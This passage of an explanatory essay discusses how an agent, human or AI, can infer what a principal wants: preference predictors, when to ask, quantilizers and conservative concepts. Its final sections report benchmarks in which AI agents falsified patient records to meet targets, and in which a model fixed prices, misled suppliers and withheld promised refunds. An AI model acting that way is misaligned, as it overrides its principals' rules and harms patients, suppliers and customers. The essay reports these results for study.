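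Funer and Hempeler rank a patient's express decisions above what others infer about her, and use her best interests only when nothing is known about her wishes. *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor* calls for safeguards in the cases where a predictor would threaten autonomy. A company could, for example, let its finance director use the trade record to fill gaps in the head's instructions but never to override her decisions.

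### Training a model on the person's own words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues answered the objection by proposing to train a language model further on material from one patient, such as emails, blog posts and medical records, and use it to predict what she would choose. Some critics think that a prediction respects a person only if it uses information she would accept as relevant to her preferences. Her own writing is more likely to meet that condition than her age or income.

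In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a later reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nobody has yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their design. They also accept that small changes in the wording of a question can change a language model's answer. But they see no reason in principle why such a tool couldn't work, and want to settle the question by experiment. They describe the Swiss model that predicted wishes about resuscitation as an early prototype. But that model learned from survey answers, so its results are little evidence of what a model could learn from years of somebody's emails.

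Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the tool faces a dilemma. If the patient has written something that bears on the decision, her family and doctors would do better to read it themselves, because they could see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. Training discards that context. If she has written nothing relevant, the model will still answer, using patterns in what other people have written. This is the group-based prediction the tool was meant to avoid, except that the answer now seems to come from the patient.

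The second half of the dilemma is particularly serious for unusual principals. A model with no relevant information about a Jehovah's Witness would probably accept a blood transfusion on her behalf, in words that sounded like hers. Someone reading the class record would at least know that it described other people.

Marchegiani illustrates conflicting evidence with Alice, an unconscious woman who will be paralysed if she survives. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people was a sin, and she often repeated this to her family and in public posts. Recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. A model trained on all of this would tend to reproduce the view she had expressed most often. The weighting formula has a similar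 fault because it counts old choices as heavily as recent ones. If the head chose layoffs in five early rounds, but regretted the fifth enough to refuse them in the sixth, the formula would still count five choices for layoffs and one against.

Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find what Alice had written about life support and quote it with dates and sources, sorted into statements for and against. Her family and doctors would then judge the statements. Marchegiani concedes that this is worse for privacy, since relatives might read things Alice never meant them to see, and that it can leave them undecided.

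The dilemma is convincing when the evidence is a clear statement or when there is none, but much evidence lies between the two. Suppose the head has never written about layoffs, but her emails over ten years show that she kept a night shift going through a slow quarter, paid to retrain two clerks and complained about a competitor who closed a depot. No single email settles what she wants, and a search for "layoffs" would miss most of them. Together they suggest that she would try other options before layoffs. Somebody has to make that inference, and relatives are not especially good at making such inferences for patients. A program could make it and show the emails it relied on, so that the finance director could check them.

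The principal could also check the prediction while she is still able to. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that their tool could draft a patient's written instructions for her to approve or correct. If she signed the draft, the family would have her decision instead of a guess. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.7 per cent agreement with an AI agent for planning future care, and suggests that such agents could act as a person's advocate, with the person and the agent coming to understand each other better over time.

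### What patients say they want

Patients favour predictors more than the academic debate might suggest. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews 16 publications and finds fewer arguments for such tools than against them. It also describes a survey of 1,169 patients, of whom 78.9 per cent would want a predictor to help if a car accident left them unable to decide, while 15.2 per cent would not.

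Most of the supporters wanted the predictor to have a limited role. Of all respondents, 54 per cent wanted their families to receive the prediction, and 18 per cent wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected. Only 7 per cent wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected. The survey asked about a predictor that made relatives' guesses more accurate, so it doesn't show that patients would support one that didn't.

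Relatives who have made such decisions take a similar view. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but they thought surrogates should decide how to use the prediction. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that predictors would be biased against minority groups. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

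An agent who relied on the survey would conclude that an unconscious patient would probably accept a predictor. He would be wrong about every patient in the 15.2 per cent who said no.

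## When should an agent use the usual means, ask, or choose another?

The finance director will sometimes misjudge what the head intends, however careful he is, so he needs to know when an estimate is good enough to act on. He thinks there is a 57 per cent chance that she wants new supplier terms. He could open talks with the suppliers, ring her first, or do something else. The best choice depends on that probability, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much trouble a question would cause.

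Let p be the probability that his favoured means is the intended one, L the loss if it isn't, and c the cost of asking. If he acts at once, he loses (1 − p)L on average. If he asks and she tells him, he loses c. He should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > c

With c set at 1, these are the losses above which a question is worthwhile:

| Chance that the favoured means is right | Ask if a mistake would cost more than |
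|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 |
| 57% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

Suppose a call would take up an hour of the head's time. If he is 57 per cent sure he has the right means, he should ask whenever the wrong one would be worse for her than losing about two hours and twenty minutes, as almost any wrong way of cutting a company's costs by a tenth would be. Even if he is 99 per cent sure, he should ask before laying off a tenth of the staff, because that mistake would be far worse for her than losing 100 hours. For decisions of this size, the record can rarely replace asking a principal he can reach. It is more useful for the many small decisions that follow from her order, and for times when he can't reach her.

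The idea is older than today's AI assistants. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who advised designers to allow for uncertainty about a user's goals and to weigh the drawbacks of resolving it through dialogue.

### What a question is worth

The simple rule assumes that one question settles everything. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version for AI agents. The agent estimates how well it could expect to do after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts how well it would expect to do by acting now. It asks only if the difference is greater than the burden of asking.

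With this version, the finance director can compare a long question (which means does the head want?) with a short one (does she want to save on staff?). If she says yes to the short question, his best guess is a hiring freeze, and if she says no, it is new supplier terms. By the earlier figures, he would then be right about 88 per cent of the time, up from 57. If the short question is half as much trouble as the long one, it is the better choice as long as a mistake would be less than about four times as much trouble as the long question. Above that, he should ask the long question.

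Many AI systems instead keep asking questions until their confidence passes a fixed level. Dong and colleagues object that this ignores the stakes. They tested language models on choosing flights, shopping online, and a guessing game in which identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. Their rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

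The answer still depends on p, which an agent can easily overestimate. If the finance director's 57 per cent should be 40, he will act on his guess in some cases where he should ask. A question also takes more of the head's time if she had no means in mind and has to choose one.

### Mistakes that can be undone

Asking is less valuable if the head can correct a mistake cheaply. Suppose she notices a wrong choice in time with probability n, and undoing it then costs r. If he acts first, the average loss is

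(1 − p)[nr + (1 − n)L]

Suppose p is 0.57, r is 1 and L is 10. If she always notices, the expected loss from acting is 0.43, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking. If she notices only half the time, the expected loss from acting rises to about 2.4, and he should ask. Acting without asking is therefore safer when the head reads a report every Friday than when she looks at the accounts once a year.

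Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this possibility into a program called REVOIR. It generates guesses about what the user might want, simulates the user's answers and corrections, and compares the value of asking with the value of acting. When users could easily correct it, it often estimated that a question would add nothing. In a household planning task where users couldn't easily correct it, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of their preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent, though it asked about five times as many questions. Language models played the users, and they may answer more patiently than the head of a company would.

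Some mistakes can't be corrected. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, compare a search that an agent can repeat with a money transfer that it can't reverse. If both have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, a rule based on confidence alone treats them the same. Their program multiplies the chance of error by the harm it would do. It then chooses among acting, checking again, rehearsing the action in a test environment and asking a person for approval, depending on whether the action can be reversed.

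In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of tasks with 20 actions each, a rule that ranked actions only by the chance of error let through a seriously harmful mistake in 14.75 per cent of tasks. Their program reduced this to 7.02 per cent with the same amount of computing. Ranking actions by chance times harm reduced it to 5.82 per cent, but sent 45 per cent more actions to a human for approval. When the program's only safeguard was to check again, whatever the action, it let through such mistakes in 15.53 per cent of tasks. Most of the gain therefore came from matching the safeguard to how reversible the action was. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each safeguard works, for example that human approval removes 96 per cent of errors, so the comparison depends on those assumptions and the percentages aren't estimates of how often real agents would do harm.

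In another test, giving the program a fixed allowance of risk for each task raised the share of harmful tasks to 11.82 per cent. Once the allowance had run out, the program used its safeguards on trivial actions. Similarly, a finance director who limited the risk he would take in a year could end up asking the head about stationery once he reached that limit.

He also doesn't have to choose a whole means at once. Suppose the head is travelling until Monday, and reaching her now would be ten times as much trouble as speaking to her then. He could leave this week's vacancies unadvertised and ask the suppliers for quotes. A company that is about to freeze hiring or lay people off doesn't need new staff, and asking for quotes doesn't commit it to anything. These two steps fit the three most likely means, which together have about 95 per cent of the probability, and he can drop either step on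 Monday. But waiting can't always be undone. If the supply contracts renew automatically on Friday, he will lose the most likely means by doing nothing.

### Looking before asking

Some of what the finance director wants to know may already be in the company's files, and reading them takes none of the head's time. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *ACCORD* that AI agents often skip this step. In one of their examples, a user asks for everything on a shopping list, and the agent orders the whole basket without noticing three items left over from earlier browsing. Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed attempts at tasks in everyday apps. In 11, the agent had not obtained a fact it needed before making a change. In another 10, it had seen the fact and acted against it.

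They then added a second agent, which held back every change until it had looked for missing facts and reviewed what the first agent had seen. With GPT-5-mini, the share of harder app tasks completed rose from 42.0 to 62.6 per cent. The finance director should similarly read the supply contracts and the head's recent emails before he rings her, because she might already have answered the question.

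A question can be almost useless if the agent asks it late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives the example of an agent that works for 30 steps on a quarterly report before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters. In the paper's tests, a question about the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent had done a tenth of the work, while a question about missing inputs remained useful until about halfway. None of the leading models tested tended to ask at the best time. Some asked too often, in up to 52 per cent of sessions, and others never asked.

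Asking often can help overall even if each question helps only a little. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked more often than the other models and gained most from asking, but on two of the three sets of tasks it gained least per question. Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18 per cent of its attempts on one set and gained more per question than any other model did on any set. Which pattern is better depends on c. A head may not mind ten questions from her only finance director, but if 30 managers each ask ten, she will have little time for anything else. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this problem for AI agents that share one human, and notes that an agent can do other work while it waits for an answer.

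### The record as evidence and as a limit

So far the agent has used the record as evidence of what the head wants. Such evidence should give way to better evidence, so if the head asks for the van-sharing pact, its rarity no longer matters. An agent can also treat the record as a limit, and refuse to go beyond what others have done even if something new looks better. This makes sense when he can't trust his own judgement of what looks better, because his measure of success leaves out something the principal cares about.

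Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a precise version of such a limit for AI systems, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. An ordinary maximiser picks the action with the highest expected score. Taylor's "quantilizer" starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top portion, such as the top tenth by probability. Ranking by score makes it more effective than merely copying people, and drawing from the base distribution keeps it away from bizarre plans.

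Taylor proved a limit on the harm that the score leaves out. If q is the share the agent draws from, then

expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution) / q

This holds because drawing from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as in the base distribution. If no action has negative harm, the average harm is also at most ten times as large.

Suppose the finance director has 100 recorded plans, all equally common, which appear to save £1,000, £2,000 and so on up to £100,000. The plan that appears to save the most has a hidden flaw that would cost the company £1 million. He doesn't know this, and the other plans are harmless.

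| He picks at random from | Average saving | Expected harm | Saving minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 plans | £50,500 | £10,000 | £40,500 |
| The best 50 | £75,500 | £20,000 | £55,500 |
| The best 10 | £95,500 | £100,000 | −£4,500 |
| The best one | £100,000 | £1,000,000 | −£900,000 |

By drawing from the best ten instead of taking the best one, he gives up only £4,500 of expected savings and reduces the expected harm by nine-tenths. But in this example he would do even better by drawing from the best 50. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the right q depends on how much better the top actions are. If all actions score about the same, the agent should copy the base distribution, because departing from it adds risk and gains nothing.

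The post's guarantee also assumes that hidden effects only make actions worse and that their average harm in the base distribution is limited. The reasoning is that someone who writes down a goal may forget some possible failures, but ought not to leave out mistakes she often makes. If hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only copying the base distribution exactly gives any guarantee. The assumption of limited average harm is doubtful for company heads. If most of the 100 companies damaged their machines by deferring maintenance, the base distribution already contains a lot of harm, and a quantilizer could multiply it.

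The limit also weakens with repetition. Two draws from the top tenth can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as before, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of a different kind of cautious AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

The method also doesn't show what a principal wants. A finance director who drew at random from good plans might choose layoffs just after the head told him to protect service. He could reduce this risk by using a base distribution that reflects what she told him, instead of the raw record.

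### Staying close to familiar examples

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, proposed a different limit in *conservative concept*, an article about AI systems that carry out tasks. Suppose someone has a category of numbers in mind and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it. "All odd numbers" is a simple category that fits, but it includes millions of numbers unlike any of the examples. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and much narrower. Yudkowsky wants the system to look for simple categories that include as little as possible, like the second one.

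His main example is an AI told to make a burrito after seeing five of them. If it learns a broad category, it might make something that counts as a burrito but contains a poison the examples never taught it to avoid. Its trainers can't list every poison, but if it stays close to the five burritos it saw, which happened to be safe, it will probably avoid poisons that nobody mentioned.

A conservative planner asked to make a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them, because that is how people usually make burritos, even if it could assemble one from molecules. If an unusual step seemed much better in other respects, the planner could flag it and ask the user to check it.

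Yudkowsky adds that the category has to cover the causes of what the system observes, since a safe burrito and a poisonous one can look identical. Cost figures have the same problem, since relabelling repairs as investment lowers the reported total just as spending less does. A finance director could stay close to familiar figures by doing either, but would have to spend less to stay close to familiar ways of producing them.

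Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, was sceptical. In a comment, he distinguished two situations (Christiano, 2016). In the first, people have a process that could tell a real burrito from a false one, given enough time. An ordinary system could then learn to make things that are definitely burritos without a special rule about conservatism. In the second, people have no such process and are just trusting that the system will extend the idea as they would, which Christiano thought hopeless. A company is mostly in the first situation, because its head can look at a proposal and say whether she accepts it. A finance director who is unsure whether a plan counts as an ordinary cost cut can show it to the head.

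Yudkowsky also warns that a powerful system searching for the highest score might find a dangerous case even within a narrow category. For example, layoffs are a familiar means, but such a system might take them to an extreme by laying off everyone who knows how to run the machines.

Both proposals can make an agent miss better new means, such as radios on tugs in 1928. Suppose the finance director assigns a total probability of 2 per cent to means that nobody in the record has used, and one of them is the best plan available. A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth would choose it at most 20 per cent of the time, and a strict copier at most 2 per cent. Yudkowsky's flag loses much less, because the agent can still propose the new means and wait for an answer. The record then limits what the finance director does without asking, but not what he can suggest. This limit does more harm if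 he can't reach the head, but so would a bad experiment that nobody had approved.

### Common but not approved

A limit based on common practice works badly if the practice is bad. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal asked 401 financial executives what they would do if their company looked likely to miss its quarterly earnings target. Eighty per cent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value. Only about 8 per cent said they would change accounting assumptions.

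An agent working for one of these executives could reasonably infer that the executive would accept deferred maintenance. But the executives are themselves agents of the shareholders, and the survey doesn't show that the shareholders approved of losing value to make a quarter look better. A finance director who answers to the head and to the board should therefore ask whose approval a common practice reflects. The low figure for accounting changes is also uncertain, since people may be reluctant to admit to them.

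People treat what is common as right when they judge human customs as well as animals. *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?* (Tworek and Cimpian, 2016) traces this partly to how people explain common things. Asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, most would probably mention that roses are beautiful. The actual reason has more to do with businesses needing a flower they could import in bulk in February. The custom seems natural and even proper when explained by the roses' beauty, but if shipping explains it, people could just as well have given something else.

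In Tworek and Cimpian's first study, 122 adults read factual reports about common habits, such as eating pizza or driving to work, and said whether things should be that way. They also rated explanations of unrelated customs. Those who preferred explanations based on the nature of the things involved were more likely to approve of the habits (a correlation of 0.30), even after adjustment for education, intelligence and politics. In a second study, the link held for typical behaviour but not for unusual behaviour, so these people weren't simply approving of everything. The link also appeared among 80 children aged four to seven. Two further experiments changed how people explained things. Tworek and Cimpian conclude from all five studies that such explanations help cause the approval. The habits were harmless, so the effect may be weaker for practices that people already find suspicious.

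The finance director can guard against the same mistake by finding out how a practice became common. The explanation "Companies lay people off because labour is their most flexible cost" makes layoffs seem inherent to business. If the director learns instead that companies here started laying people off when two banks demanded it in 2009, it remains an open question whether this company should do so.

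A careful record of accepted practice would exclude some bad means but not others. It would leave out falsified accounts, however common they were, because even the companies that falsify them don't openly count this among their ways of saving money. But many businesses exaggerate a rival's offer to get a discount or make refunds hard to claim, and managers may joke about it. The record would include those means, so the finance director can't rely on it to keep him away from them. A rough test is whether companies tell the people affected what they are doing. Companies usually tell their suppliers that they want lower prices, but not that they have exaggerated a rival's offer.

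### AI agents with a number to reach

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests how AI agents behave when a permitted method won't reach the target. It uses 40 scenarios in fields such as medicine, finance and logistics. Each gives the agent a role, some ethical or legal rules, files and tools, and a performance target. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial has to invite at least 50 a day, but only 30 qualify. It can report the shortfall or alter records so that more patients appear to qualify.

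The current version of the benchmark covers 12 models, including several released in 2026. Other language models judged each agent's actions. Claude Opus 4.7 committed serious violations in none of its 80 runs, GPT-5.5 in 21.2 per cent of its runs and Grok 4.20 in 62.8 per cent. Nine of the 12 models committed them in at least a quarter of their runs.

One version of each scenario demanded the target, and the other only made clear that a good result depended on it. Across all pairs in which both runs worked, agents broke the rules in about 34 per cent of the runs that demanded the target and 29 per cent of those that didn't, so softening the order helped only a little. The setting could matter far more. In two scenarios with similar data and tools, agents broke the rules in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant renewal.

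When Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own violations, the models judged about 83 per cent of them unethical, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the violations. Newer models didn't reliably do better. Violation rates fell from older to newer models in five families and rose in four, although many of the changes were small enough to be chance.

The scenarios are invented, and no person checked the judges' scores, so the percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents break rules. The agents had read the rules, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they can infer unstated ones. But a system that breaks a written rule to reach a numerical target is unlikely to follow a standard its principal never stated. Falsifying patient records isn't an accepted way to do any job, so an agent could have ruled it out without better estimates of what principals usually want.

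Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, has reported conduct closer to what some businesses do. In its Vending-Bench simulations, an agent runs vending machines and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, had earned more than any earlier model. The model also coordinated prices with competitors, misled suppliers and failed to pay refunds it had promised.

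Price-fixing is illegal in most countries but not rare, and buyers are well known to bluff suppliers. An agent that learned about business from written accounts would have met all of these practices. The instruction made the inference harder, because "whatever it takes" could mean "use any method" or only "work as hard as you can". A company head who said it to her finance director would nearly always mean the second, and he would know that from her other orders. Since nobody in the simulation lost real money, the model may also have treated it as a game, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do with a real company.

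### What developers tell their models

AI developers have written guidance on incomplete instructions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and look for its purpose and the person's unstated standards. Someone who asks for a bug fix, for example, presumably doesn't want the program rewritten in another language. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says they should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, without going beyond what the person wants. They should also weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of a question, and prefer actions that are easy to undo.

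This guidance is consistent with the asking rule, but a model must estimate the numbers itself. Claude's constitution also suggests asking what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position, which is a different reference class from everyone who has done the job. If 80 per cent of executives would cut maintenance to meet a target, a model that copied the typical executive would cut it too, while one that copied a conscientious executive would at least say how the cut would affect the machines.

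However, the higher standard can mislead an agent about what a principal wants. A conscientious executive might prefer a freeze to layoffs, while the head might want layoffs, which are lawful and hers to choose. If the finance director used the standard to pick the means, he would replace her judgement with that of someone more like himself. He can instead use it to rule out means he shouldn't use for anyone, then choose among the rest based on her words, her past choices and the record.
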